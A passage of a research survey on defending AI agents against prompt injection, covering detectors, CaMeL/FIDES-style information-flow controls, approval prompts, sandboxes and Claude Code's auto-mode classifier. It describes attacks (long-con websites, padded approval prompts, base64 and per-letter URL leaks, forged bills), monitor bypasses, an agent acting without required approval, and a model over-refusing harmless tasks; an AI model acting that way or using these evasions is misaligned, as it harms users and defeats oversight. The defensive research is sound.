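Part of the explanation is that many unauthorized actions never reached AttriGuard's stricter check, in which a model reviews the details. The software automatically let through actions that reappeared unchanged in the second attempt, which included 138 of the 240 unauthorized actions and 70 of the authorized ones. The model blocked 85% of the unauthorized actions it reviewed and 66% of the authorized ones.

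AttriGuard looked better when the researchers let agents finish their work. They used 14 ordinary AgentDojo tasks and added an instruction that conflicted with the user's request. The unauthorized result occurred in 17 of 70 runs without AttriGuard and 2 of 70 with it. The authorized result occurred in 38 runs without it and 47 with it, though with so few tasks this increase could be due to chance.

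After AttriGuard stopped an unauthorized action, the agent went back to the user's task and succeeded in 12 of 13 cases, but it recovered in none of the nine cases where AttriGuard stopped an authorized action. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent may not retry an action after being wrongly told it was an attack.

### Telling the detector what the agent is for

A detector can do better with more context. In *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents*, a Microsoft study from November 2026, Copty, Haiby and colleagues gave a detector a profile of the agent's purpose, permitted tasks, tools and data. A security agent may have good reason to analyse an injection that a travel agent should ignore, so the same text can be acceptable in one product and not in another.

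They tested this on 887 invented interactions with 35 agents, which the detector had to sort into legitimate requests, requests outside the agent's job, deliberate misuse and attacks. They scored the results with F1, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of real cases caught. Averaged over the four categories, F1 was 43% when the detector was given only the interaction, 45% when it also had the company's policies and the agent's settings, and 79% when it had the profile instead. The profile added no new facts, so most of the improvement came from organising the existing ones. For attacks alone, the profile-based detector scored 72% and PIGuard scored 36.8%.

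The profile also helped a monitor identify which finished AgentDojo runs contained a successful attack. The monitor's AUROC was 0.949 with the profile and 0.843 without it. AlignmentCheck, an existing monitor that compares the agent's behaviour with the user's request, reached 0.909. Reviewing finished runs can reveal an attack, but the money may already be in Mallory's account by then.

Copty and colleagues had only 97 runs without an attack, too few to say much about false alarms in everyday use, but their results allow a rough estimate. About 24% of the test runs were successful attacks, and at the standard threshold, 76% of the profile-based monitor's alarms were correct. That means false alarms on roughly 9% of the other runs, most of which contained a failed attack. If that rate held in ordinary use, and one run in 1,000 were a successful attack, only about one alarm in 100 would be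 real. For AlignmentCheck, which raised fewer false alarms at that threshold, it would be about one in 14. Runs with no attack in them may well cause fewer false alarms than these test runs did. A company could also raise the threshold, but it would then miss more attacks.

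## Can rules about authority and data flow tell them apart?

The detectors in the last section estimate whether an action looks wrong. Other defences record where each piece of data came from and apply fixed rules about who may give instructions. These rules hold no matter how persuasive an injection is. They distinguish features from attacks well when the user's request determines what should happen, but less well when the user leaves part of the decision to an outside document, such as by asking an assistant to pay a bill.

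### Informing and authorizing

*AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) states the principle behind most of these defences, that outside content may inform an agent's reasoning but can't authorize an action. For example, a website's documentation may describe an address as an "audit" endpoint. The agent can use that description to understand the software, but permission to send reports there has to come from the user or from the policy of the organization that runs the agent.

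Siu and colleagues turn the principle into the four questions from the first section and apply them to the command "Delete file with ID '13'". If the file's owner gives the command, it passes all four. If the command comes from a payload in an untrusted document, it fails the first, because a document has no authority to command the agent, and the second, because nobody approved the task. But it passes the third, because once the agent has adopted the document's goal, deleting file 13 serves that goal. A system therefore has to check the questions together.

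The third question matters when the task is legitimate. An agent told to free up storage might delete the production database to do it. The order and the task are both proper, but the task doesn't justify the action. The fourth covers information that crosses a boundary. A legal agent might learn a sealed witness's identity in one case and later mention it to a lawyer on another.

Siu and colleagues concede that telling a bad task from a bad action can require guessing the agent's intent. The first and fourth questions are easier to implement in software, because a program can track where data came from.

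### CaMeL

Information-flow control labels data by where it came from and who may see it, and checks the labels before each action. CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, combines this with a strict separation between planning and reading. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a database of job applicants and send the summary to Julie on Slack.

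1. A "privileged" model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short Python program that queries the database, summarises the result and messages Julie.
2. An interpreter, the software that runs the program, stores the query result in a variable. The privileged model never sees its contents.
3. Something has to read the applicants' details to summarise them, so the program hands the variable to a second, "quarantined" model that has no tools. An injection in the database can spoil the summary, but it can't make this model send anything.
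4. The interpreter labels every value with its origin and permitted readers. A value computed from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. A policy might forbid emailing private data to anyone without the right to read it.

In the London example, the user who wants an article summarised gets a program that fetches and summarises it. That program has no step that opens a car-search site, and nothing in the article can add one. The user who wants a car gets a program that includes the search. CaMeL can therefore treat two identical requests differently, depending on where the decision to send them came from.

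The protection has some gaps. Outside text can determine which branch of a program runs, as in "if the reply is yes, book the room". Peters-Gill and colleagues add that the interpreter can miss this influence and leave a trusted label on a value that an untrusted condition determined. *CaMeLoT* (2026) notes that each policy check considers only the current call, so a series of individually permitted calls could still be harmful together.

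### FIDES

CaMeL commits to a program before seeing any data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduced Microsoft's FIDES, which instead lets the planning model choose one step at a time.

FIDES gives data two labels. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read a text that combines them:

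{Ann, Bob, Carol} ∩ {Bob, Carol, Dan} = {Bob, Carol}.

The integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything that mixes the two is untrusted.

When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores the text in a variable and gives the planning model only the variable's name, which the model can pass to other tools. The model can also read the variable's contents, but the software then treats the whole conversation as untrusted and blocks consequential actions such as payments.

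A quarantined model offers a way around this. Suppose the user wants a calendar event if any of the latest three emails requests a meeting. The quarantined model reads the emails and gives the planner only a yes or no. If the answer is yes, the quarantined model extracts the date and participants, which go straight into the calendar call. The emails influence the plan by a single bit, which is too little to carry an instruction. A stranger can still get a bogus meeting into the calendar, but can't get the agent to forward the user's mail.

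### What the benchmarks found

According to *ConfGuard* (2026), CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the benchmark from earlier sections.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies switched on. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected these and found no real injection among them.

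Averaged over AgentDojo's four environments, the ordinary agent completed 84% of legitimate tasks with GPT-4o, while FIDES with policies completed only 50%. With OpenAI's stronger o1 model, the figures were 84% and 61%. An ordinary agent with the same policies completed 42% with GPT-4o and 44% with o1, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the lost tasks. The paper also reports that FIDES with the policies switched off lost only 6.3 points with o1, but FIDES provides no guarantees in that setting.

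The security result also depends on how the data is labeled. The researchers marked as untrusted every data field that at least one AgentDojo attack targets. This suits a controlled experiment, but a company can't know in advance which fields attackers will target.

In October 2026 Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the CaMeL paper, published results with newer models. They split AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents, each running CaMeL, and set no security policies, so this isn't an exact replication of the experiment that produced the 77% figure.

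| Model | Tasks completed without CaMeL | Tasks completed with CaMeL | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 91.1% | 84.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 2.1% | 0.0% |

Fable 5's completion rates exclude the 52 of 97 harmless tasks that it refused. The researchers suspect the model recognised the benchmark as a security test.

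Better models lose less utility under CaMeL, probably because they write better programs. They also need it less against these particular attacks. GPT-5.5 resisted all of them without CaMeL, so adding it lowered utility by 13 points with no security benefit that the benchmark could measure. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since stronger attacks that adapt to the model have worked against every leading model in a large public contest.

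The few attacks that got past CaMeL all exploited the handover between agents. One agent copied text from a web page into its message to a second agent, which treated the whole message as its user's instructions. When outside data was sent through a separate channel that the second agent's planner can't read, no attacks succeeded, but GPT-5.5's completion rate fell further, to 66.0%.

Most of the lost tasks failed because the agent had to see some data before it was clear that a step was needed, and by then the program was fixed. Open-ended tasks are affected most, and *Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira et al., 2026) cites a result of 0% for CaMeL on those in another benchmark, AgentDyn. CaMeL is also slow, because one task can involve writing a program, rewriting it after errors and making several extra calls to the quarantined model (*ToolFence*, 2026).

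### "Pay the attached bill"

Suppose a user tells an agent to pay the attached bill. The bill comes from outside, so its text is untrusted, but it is the only source of the payee's account number. The user has authorized a payment and let the bill determine who receives it.

In its strict form, Costa and colleagues' rule for consequential actions requires that the decision to act and every detail of the action come from trusted sources. It blocks the payment whether the bill is genuine or forged.

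For their tests they used a looser form, which checks where the decision came from but ignores the labels on the details. The planner can leave the bill in a variable, have the quarantined model copy out the account number and amount, and pass these to the payment tool. The agent can now pay the genuine bill, but it would also pay a forged one. A forger can redirect the money without hijacking the agent, which is still doing exactly what the user asked. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) contains a similar exception in its model of CaMeL. The example policy requires an email's subject and body to be trusted, but allows the recipient's address to come from an untrusted email.

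Even the looser rule blocked many of AgentDojo's banking tasks, in which the agent has to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Once the planner opens the file, the software treats the conversation as untrusted and refuses to schedule a payment. With GPT-4o, FIDES completed 52.5% of the banking tasks, compared with 98.8% for the ordinary agent.

A company could also use the bill to select a payee from a list of suppliers it already has on file. The table shows how four bills would be handled under each rule.

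| Rule | Genuine bill, known supplier | Genuine bill, new supplier | Forged bill, attacker's account | Inflated bill, known supplier's account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every detail must be trusted | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| The bill may name any payee | Paid | Paid | Paid | Paid |
| The bill may select a saved payee | Paid | Stopped | Stopped | Paid |

FIDES has a suitable mechanism, because it can restrict the quarantined model's answer to a fixed set of options. With 32 suppliers on file, the bill's influence on the choice of payee is at most log₂ 32, or 5 bits. Costa and colleagues didn't test such a rule. The rule also wouldn't limit the amount paid, so the company would still need a spending limit or a matching purchase order.

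An attacker would next try to get onto the list. One AgentDojo attack changes the recipient of a recurring payment, and Siu and colleagues pair it with a legitimate case in which a customer updates a utility payment after a billing change. Someone has to decide which account changes are genuine, and they can't tell from the bill alone.

### Records of past runs

Sequeira and colleagues' Agent-Sentry, from March 2026, learns its rules from an agent's earlier legitimate work. It records each tool call and the source of every detail in it, for example whether an email address came from the user's request or from a web page. It then checks each new action in up to three stages.

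A classifier compares the sequence of calls and their sources with past runs, and labels the action as allowed, blocked or ambiguous. An email agent that forwards a message and then deletes it would stand out, because an attacker might delete the message to hide the theft. If an action is ambiguous, the software checks sensitive values such as account numbers against a list of known values, and allows the action if they are on the list and came from trusted sources. A language model judges the remaining actions by comparing them with the user's request.

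On AgentDojo and AgentDyn combined, Agent-Sentry blocked 94.3% of the injections that would otherwise have succeeded and allowed about 95% of legitimate runs. These are good results for a system that needs no handwritten policies, but they are averages over a set of tests, whereas CaMeL and FIDES rule out certain attacks by design.

Sequeira and colleagues also built a benchmark with about 30 times as many user requests, on which Agent-Sentry blocked over 96% of attacks and preserved up to 96.4% of utility. They put sensitive details directly in its requests, because many requests in the older benchmarks left these details entirely to untrusted content. That makes the new benchmark less informative about the attached bill. A payment to a new supplier is unlike anything in the records, so Agent-Sentry would probably pass it to the language model, which has no independent knowledge of the supplier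 either.

### Checking the target and the effect

AIRGuard, from May 2026, sits between the agent and its tools. It translates each proposed call into a standard description of the type of action, its target, its expected effect and the content that prompted it. It then checks whether the permission for the current task covers that action on that target.

In AIRGuard, a permission records who granted it, what it covers and when it expires. Web pages and tool outputs can't grant permission, and a step's permission can be narrower than the task's but never wider. For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk, such as by inspecting a script before running it. If the estimate is high, it may ask the user, isolate the action or block it. Missing permission can't be offset by a low estimate. AIRGuard keeps a record of earlier steps, so it can react when an agent reads a secret and then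 contacts an outside server.

On DTAP-150, a set of tasks in areas such as finance and law, AIRGuard reduced attack success against Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 7% to 1%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 90% to 72%. With GPT-5.3-codex, attack success fell from 27% to 3% and completed tasks from 90% to 78%. The drop in completed tasks was smaller on AgentTrap, which tests malicious add-ons for agents. There, attack success against Sonnet fell from 36.3% to 5.5% and completed tasks from 88% to 84%. Each benchmark has only 50 legitimate tasks, so one task accounts for two percentage points.

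Qin and colleagues also tried putting AIRGuard's policy into the model's prompt without enforcing it. With GPT-5.4-mini on DTAP-150, attack success fell from 22% to 17% and utility stayed at 86%. Enforcing the policy in software reduced attack success to 4%, but it also reduced utility to 75%.

### When the outside party behaves well at first

A website can also get an agent to rely on it before it attacks. In *The Long Con on the Web*, Xu, Dong and colleagues (2026) built sites that gave a coding agent five pieces of correct advice that the agent could verify. The sites then presented a harmful action as the next step of the task. In one case, a site claimed that an agent preparing a travel reimbursement had to send a signed confirmation letter to an outside mailbox.

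The researchers ran 56 such scenarios with up to two attempts each. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.5, took the harmful action in 85.7% of them when the site helped first, compared with 25.0% when it didn't. For ZCode, running the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash, the rates were 67.9% with help and 37.5% without.

All the defences they then compared, including the one named after CaMeL, were prompt instructions, so the results don't measure the original systems.

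| Defence | Attack success, ZCode | Attack success, Codex | Tasks completed, ZCode | Tasks completed, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.9% | 85.7% | 92.9% | 94.6% |
| Rank instructions by source | 17.9% | 12.5% | 69.6% | 83.9% |
| Check identifiers in a registry | 12.5% | 17.9% | 91.1% | 92.9% |
| CaMeL-style trust labels | 14.3% | 0.0% | 94.6% | 83.9% |
| Separate instructions from facts | 21.4% | 8.9% | 94.6% | 80.4% |
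| Action-authorization separation | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |

The last defence, Xu and colleagues' own, permits a sensitive action only under three conditions: the user or a system rule ordered it, or the user endorsed it; no safe alternative would achieve the goal; and the company's permission table allows it. A website's record of correct advice doesn't count as permission.

The perfect score is partly due to the test's design. Every scenario had a safe way to finish the task without the harmful action, so a defence could block that action without preventing the task from being finished. The scenarios don't test what happens when an outside guide recommends an unusual step that the task requires.

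The real CaMeL would presumably have stopped the attack, since its planner never reads the website. For the same reason, the agent couldn't have changed its plan to follow the five pieces of good advice.

### Approvals that arrive by email

One objection to isolating outside text is that it often contains real permission. A manager may approve a refund by email, and an agent that treats every email only as data would seemingly have to ignore the approval.

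The agent can act on an emailed approval if the user provides for it in advance, for example by saying, "If Maria approves the refund by email, pay it." The user then sets the condition, and the email only determines whether it is met. CaMeL can write the condition as a branch in its program, and FIDES can reduce the email to a yes or no.

A forged email can also contain an approval, so the software has to check who sent it. Costa and colleagues use labels that can list the people who might have written a piece of data, and they note that mail servers can authenticate a sender's address. A policy could then accept an approval only if no one but Maria could have written it. This wouldn't help if an attacker had taken over Maria's account. An internal address also doesn't make a message safe in general. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) includes attackers inside the organization who send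 the same malicious email as an outsider would, and notes that whether an email counts as untrusted depends on the policy of the company using the agent.

The objection holds for approvals that nobody foresaw. If the user asks for a summary of Maria's email, and the email adds that the assistant may also send the contract to the client, a strict system won't send it. The user can read the summary and give the order, which takes another message and some time. That seems reasonable for a contract, but an assistant that handles dozens of small requests a day would lose much of its usefulness. Treating Maria's emails as commands would save the time, but it would let anyone who can write as Maria direct the assistant.

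### Who writes the policies

Someone has to set these rules in advance. According to *APEX* (2026), authorization "has to be stated rather than read off the execution". Costa and colleagues chose a policy for each of 27 tools in AgentDojo, including stricter ones for payments than for Slack messages. Peters-Gill and colleagues set no policies because any choice would have been arbitrary and shaped the results. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL out of one comparison partly because its policies are specific to each benchmark.

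The work divides fairly naturally among the tool's developer, the organization and the user. The developer knows what the tool does, such as whether it sends data outside. The organization knows which suppliers it pays, who may approve a refund and which records are confidential. Only the user knows what today's task is. People who use an agent at home have no security department to do the organization's part, so they will usually get the vendor's defaults.

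A system called Progent uses a language model to draft policies from the user's request, but Sequeira and colleagues object that people still have to correct the drafts. Agent-Sentry avoids most of the policy writing by learning from past runs, but the company must still make sure those runs were legitimate and decide which of the agent's sources to trust.

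## Does asking the user for approval work?

Rules about authority need someone to state in advance what the user wants. When nobody has, software can ask the user, who knows whether they wanted a car search in London. Most AI products therefore ask for approval before at least some actions. But in the largest study so far, people approved a clearly dangerous command about 86% of the time. Companies have also begun to ask less often and leave more decisions to software.

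### What the products ask

ChatGPT shows a dialog titled "Check this link is safe" when OpenAI's public index doesn't contain the link's exact address. In the dialog, OpenAI says that it hasn't verified the link and that opening it may share data from the conversation with another company's site. The dialog also shows the address and lets the user copy or open the link. OpenAI requires confirmation for every link to a website that asks not to be catalogued, even when the address contains nothing private.

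OpenAI calls the mechanism behind these prompts Safe Url. It either shows the user the information about to be sent or blocks the request and tells the agent to find another way. Safe Url also covers page visits in Atlas, OpenAI's browser, and searches in its Deep Research agent.

Users can't always tell from the settings when an agent will ask for approval. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode asked before every action that had a permission setting, and the researchers found no way to approve these actions in advance. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Claude's chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but Claude once created an email draft without asking while the setting was on. Its stated explanation was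 that it had inferred permission from the request. A draft does little harm, but someone who chose that setting would expect to be asked.

### What a person needs to know

To decide well, a user needs to know what data the agent would send, who would receive it, and why the agent would send it. ChatGPT's link dialog shows the data fairly well if the address is readable. A user who lives in London, asked for an article summary and sees `example.com/car_search/London` can recognise their home city. The address also shows which site would receive the data, but not who owns the site or reads its logs. The dialog doesn't show whether the address came from the user's request or from a page the agent read, so the user has to work out the reason alone.

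Suppose the address is `example.com/car_search/TG9uZG9u`. The last part is "London" in base64, which hardly anyone would recognise. Parcel-tracking codes and chart definitions look much the same, so users who refuse every unreadable address will lose ordinary features, while those who accept them will sometimes leak data. Showing the decoded information would help, if the software can recognise it. But this wouldn't expose an attack that spells out a name by opening one address per letter, since no single address contains anything private.

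Prompts from coding agents have a similar weakness. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a 2026 analysis of 290 incident reports, points out that these prompts show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. Uninformative prompts played a part in 31 of the reports, and automatic approval of everything played a part in 80.

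An attacker may also be able to influence the approval prompt itself. In Lies-in-the-Loop attacks, the attacker pads the prompt with harmless text until the dangerous part is out of view, or gets the agent to write a misleading summary. In *The Verifiable Action Card*, Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) propose building the prompt from the pending action instead. Their software reads the recipient, amount and destination from the form the agent is about to submit. It shows these details, and whether they came from the user or the page, in the browser's own interface, where a web page can't alter them. Just before the agent acts, the software checks that the action is still the one the user approved.

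In 24 test scenarios, attacks succeeded 68–100% of the time without this card, depending on the model, and never with it. The agent completed 78% of legitimate tasks. However, a program stood in for the person who approves or refuses. The test therefore shows that the card contained enough information to stop these attacks, but not that people would read it.

The tool also has to ask before it acts. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received reports of three flaws in Claude Code that let a downloaded project run code before the user had said whether they trusted its folder. Anthropic fixed them by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it processes the project's settings.

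### How often people say yes

Claude Code's users approved 93% of its permission prompts in one Anthropic count and 97% in a later one, reported in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures alone don't show carelessness, since most of the commands were probably safe. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval, which suggests they do read some requests, though they may reject a plan because they want a different design rather than because it is dangerous. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts altogether.

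Anthropic also commissioned a controlled study with 1,053 paid testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers were not working on their own projects and knew they were being evaluated, though not on what. They had less to lose than a developer at work, so 13.6% may be lower than the rate in real use. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was about to replace the prompts. It is harder to attribute the decline over a session to these conditions, because they were the same early and late.

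Even attentive people can miss a problem. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused visible failures, but often missed silent ones while feeling highly confident. The study concerned finished work, not approval prompts, but data leaks are also usually silent, as in the eBay experiment described earlier.

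Browser makers had the same problem with security warnings long before AI agents existed. Summing up decades of research, Irshad and colleagues write that warnings fail when people have grown used to them or misunderstand them, and succeed when they are clear and accurate and recommend a choice. That history suggests keeping prompts rare and specific rather than giving up on them.

### A day with an assistant

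In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people from outside the software industry, who are more typical users than developers. They supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, such as answering email and booking an airport ride. Seven of the actions, including buying a lounge pass and reading private messages, went beyond what the user had asked for.

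One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, a model approved some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" separately for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | Average prompts | Unrequested actions blocked | Unrequested actions approved when asked |
|---|---|---|---|
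| Asked every time | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% |
| Model reviews first | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% |
| Rules set in advance | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% |

The people who answered every prompt did much better than Anthropic's testers. There were only 18 prompts, and each described the action in plain language, with the data, recipient or amount. Unrequested actions were also common enough to keep people alert. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because a traveller might be glad the assistant called the airport to confirm a flight. In the first group, 88% approved that call, but they refused about two thirds of the other six actions.

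In the second group, the model passed all seven unrequested actions on to participants, so the actions went ahead only when a participant approved them. The third group chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and then approved two thirds of the unrequested actions they saw. Yan's data can't show why they approved more than the other groups. Participants in all three groups felt they had a high degree of control.

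### Confining the agent

If an agent can do little damage, its software needs to ask for approval less often. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes a sandbox in which Claude Code can change files only in the current project and connect only to approved servers. Claude Code asks the user before going beyond these limits. Both limits are necessary. A hijacked agent could send out the user's login keys without the network limit, or tamper with the system and escape the sandbox without the file limit.

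Sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic. The remaining prompts are also more informative, because each concerns a step across a boundary. But it is a mistake to treat everything inside the boundary as safe, because an approved server can still deliver files to a thief, as the Files API case showed. A tired user may also approve a command that runs outside the sandbox.

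Anthropic relies less on the user's judgement in Claude Cowork, because most office workers can't read shell commands. Cowork's virtual machine can access only the folders the user has selected. Fixed limits like this also help when the user has been fooled. An employee who pasted an attacker's prompt into Claude Code had in effect already approved the theft, and Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic could have stopped it.

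### Approving a plan, or only the risky steps

Many developers would prefer to make fewer, larger decisions. *Hedwig* (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of coding agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and another two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened.

A plan is easier to judge than a stream of commands, but it leaves out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a person who approves a high-level plan can't catch a mistake in a low-level input. For example, a user may approve "email the summary to the client," and the agent may then fill in someone else's address. The agent may also change its plan after reading something new. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, recommends keeping the original limits in force when this happens.

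Another option is to ask only before actions that are irreversible or send data out, but this depends on the developer classifying actions correctly. A developer who classifies page fetches as harmless will miss data leaked through the URL, but asking about every fetch will flood the user with prompts again.

*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) used a simulation to compare two rules for when to ask the user for approval. Asking about the most severe actions added nothing to a strict security policy, because the policy already blocked them. Asking when untrusted data had influenced a permitted action reduced attack success from 23.1% to 8.7%, with about one prompt for every two harmless tasks. A program reviewed the requests, so the benefit would be smaller with people who approve nearly everything.

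### Letting a second model decide

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a second model that decides whether an action may proceed. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the web pages and files the agent has read. Text on an attacker's page therefore can't reach the classifier directly, and the agent's explanations can't influence its decision.

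This should work well for the London example. The classifier would receive a request for a summary, followed by a visit to a car-search site, and could detect the mismatch without the article. It would be less reliable if the user had asked the agent to try whichever site the article recommends, because it couldn't check the recommendation. Anthropic accepts this limitation in return for resistance to injections.

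A fast first check flags suspicious actions, and a slower one reconsiders them. Together they wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's employees. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as authorized by the user. For instance, a request to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) doesn't authorize overwriting the project's history. A wrong block usually causes little disruption, since Claude looks for another way, and after three blocks in a row Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

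Auto mode would have blocked 937 (89%) of the 1,053 dangerous commands in the study of paid testers. The testers refused only six that auto mode would have allowed. Requiring both to approve each command would have stopped 943, so human review would have added less than one percentage point. Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant prompts but notes that it still missed 11%.

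Results are much worse when the user's instructions are ambiguous. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li et al., 2026) tested an early version of auto mode on 128 tasks that left the permitted scope or risk unclear. Auto mode let through 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authority, partly because its classifier doesn't check edits to files within the project. Among the actions it did check, the classifier missed 70% of the unauthorized ones and blocked 32% of the authorized ones. Ji and colleagues chose these tasks to be difficult, so their figures don't contradict Anthropic's.

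Anthropic also commissioned a test from the company Trajectory Labs, and none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode, so the test is better evidence of the models' resistance than of the classifier's effect. OpenAI's Codex has a similar reviewer, which lowered the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% with full access to 5.83%.

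Willison would like more independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download test files by running a second package, which secretly steals data. Developers normally run commands like this, and he doubts that any version of auto mode could recognise the theft. Crosley reports in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that Rehberger got past auto mode in August 2026, in a small number of trials.

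Auto mode became the default for most Claude Code subscribers that month, and *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the starting mode on every plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. It has also set some rules that no prompt can override. The classifier should never approve sending code or secrets to an outside party, so a developer with a good reason to send them must leave auto mode or run the command by hand.

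## What do users lose when the features are blocked or restricted?

A developer who has to leave auto mode to send a file loses a little time. Users lose more with other defences. A filter can block a legitimate action and make the task fail, as AgentWatcher did with many users' tasks when hostile text was present. A company can remove a feature, so that nobody can attempt the task. Even a check that lets every legitimate action through takes time and computing power on each one.

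### Why rare attacks make filters expensive

As a hypothetical example, suppose one page fetch in 100,000 is hostile, and a filter catches every hostile fetch but wrongly stops 0.4% of legitimate ones. In 100,000 fetches, the filter would stop one attack and about 400 fetches that users wanted.

The filter wrongly blocks only 0.4% of legitimate fetches, but legitimate fetches are so common that this amounts to about 400 wrong blocks per attack. Halving the error rate would still leave 200. For even half of its blocks to be correct, the filter could wrongly block only one legitimate fetch in 100,000. If it prompts the user instead of blocking, the user sees about 400 needless prompts for each useful one, and people who see many prompts soon approve nearly all of them.

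Wrong blocks affect a larger share of tasks than of fetches, because one task can involve many fetches. If a task needs 20 fetches and each has an independent 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, the chance of losing at least one is 1 − 0.996²⁰, or 7.7%. Even a check that made no mistakes but took one second per fetch would make users wait a total of about 28 hours for each attack it stopped.

How many failed fetches are acceptable depends on what the attack would have done. Four hundred may be reasonable to keep a hospital's records private, but not to hide one person's home city. Willison argues that 99% is a failing grade in security, because an attacker will look for the 1% that gets through. But making a filter more sensitive usually means it also blocks more legitimate requests. Willison would rather remove one part of the lethal trifecta, generally the agent's ability to send data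 out, which means users lose a feature.

Benchmarks can hide how common false alarms would be in ordinary use, because they contain so many attacks. In *From Detection to Decision* (2026), attacks made up 88.2% of the test cases. With that mix, if a filter caught 90% of attacks and flagged 1% of harmless texts, over 99% of its alarms would be correct. If only one text in 100,000 were hostile, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be correct. The detectors in the study did much worse than this hypothetical filter, catching between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks when their thresholds were set to flag 1% of harmless texts.

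### Harmless text with suspicious words

Classifiers can learn to react to words that often appear in injections, whatever the rest of the text says. NotInject, a test set from *InjecGuard* (2024), measures how often this causes false alarms. To build it, *InjecGuard* ranked words by frequency in known injections and in ordinary prompts, and picked those that ranked much higher in the injections. The paper then removed unsuitable words and used language models to write harmless prompts containing the rest, so any alarm on NotInject is false. One such prompt might ask how to make a spreadsheet ignore the previous row.

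Some models flag prompts more often when they contain more of these words. In *Safety Reconstructed* (2026), a guard model called Granite flagged 1.77% of prompts with one trigger word and 10.62% of those with three. The paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none. Each group contains only about 113 prompts, so Granite flagged two prompts in the first group and twelve in the second.

Better training data can reduce false alarms. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studied probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. A standard probe flagged a median of 98% of harmless look-alikes in applications it had been trained on. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced this to 11%, and the probe still caught nearly all plain-text attacks.

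NotInject doesn't test tool output, which is most of what an agent reads. Copty and colleagues note that PIGuard, the classifier from earlier sections, was released with NotInject and trained to avoid false alarms. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested PIGuard and fourteen other detectors on ordinary tool results. Liu ran the correct tool calls for 97 AgentDojo tasks, with no attacker or language model involved, and collected 339 results.

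PIGuard flagged 29.5% of the tool results. A task usually needs several results, so an agent that discarded the flagged ones would have failed 59.8% of the tasks. In one case, PIGuard gave its highest score to a banking tool's confirmation that it had updated a password.

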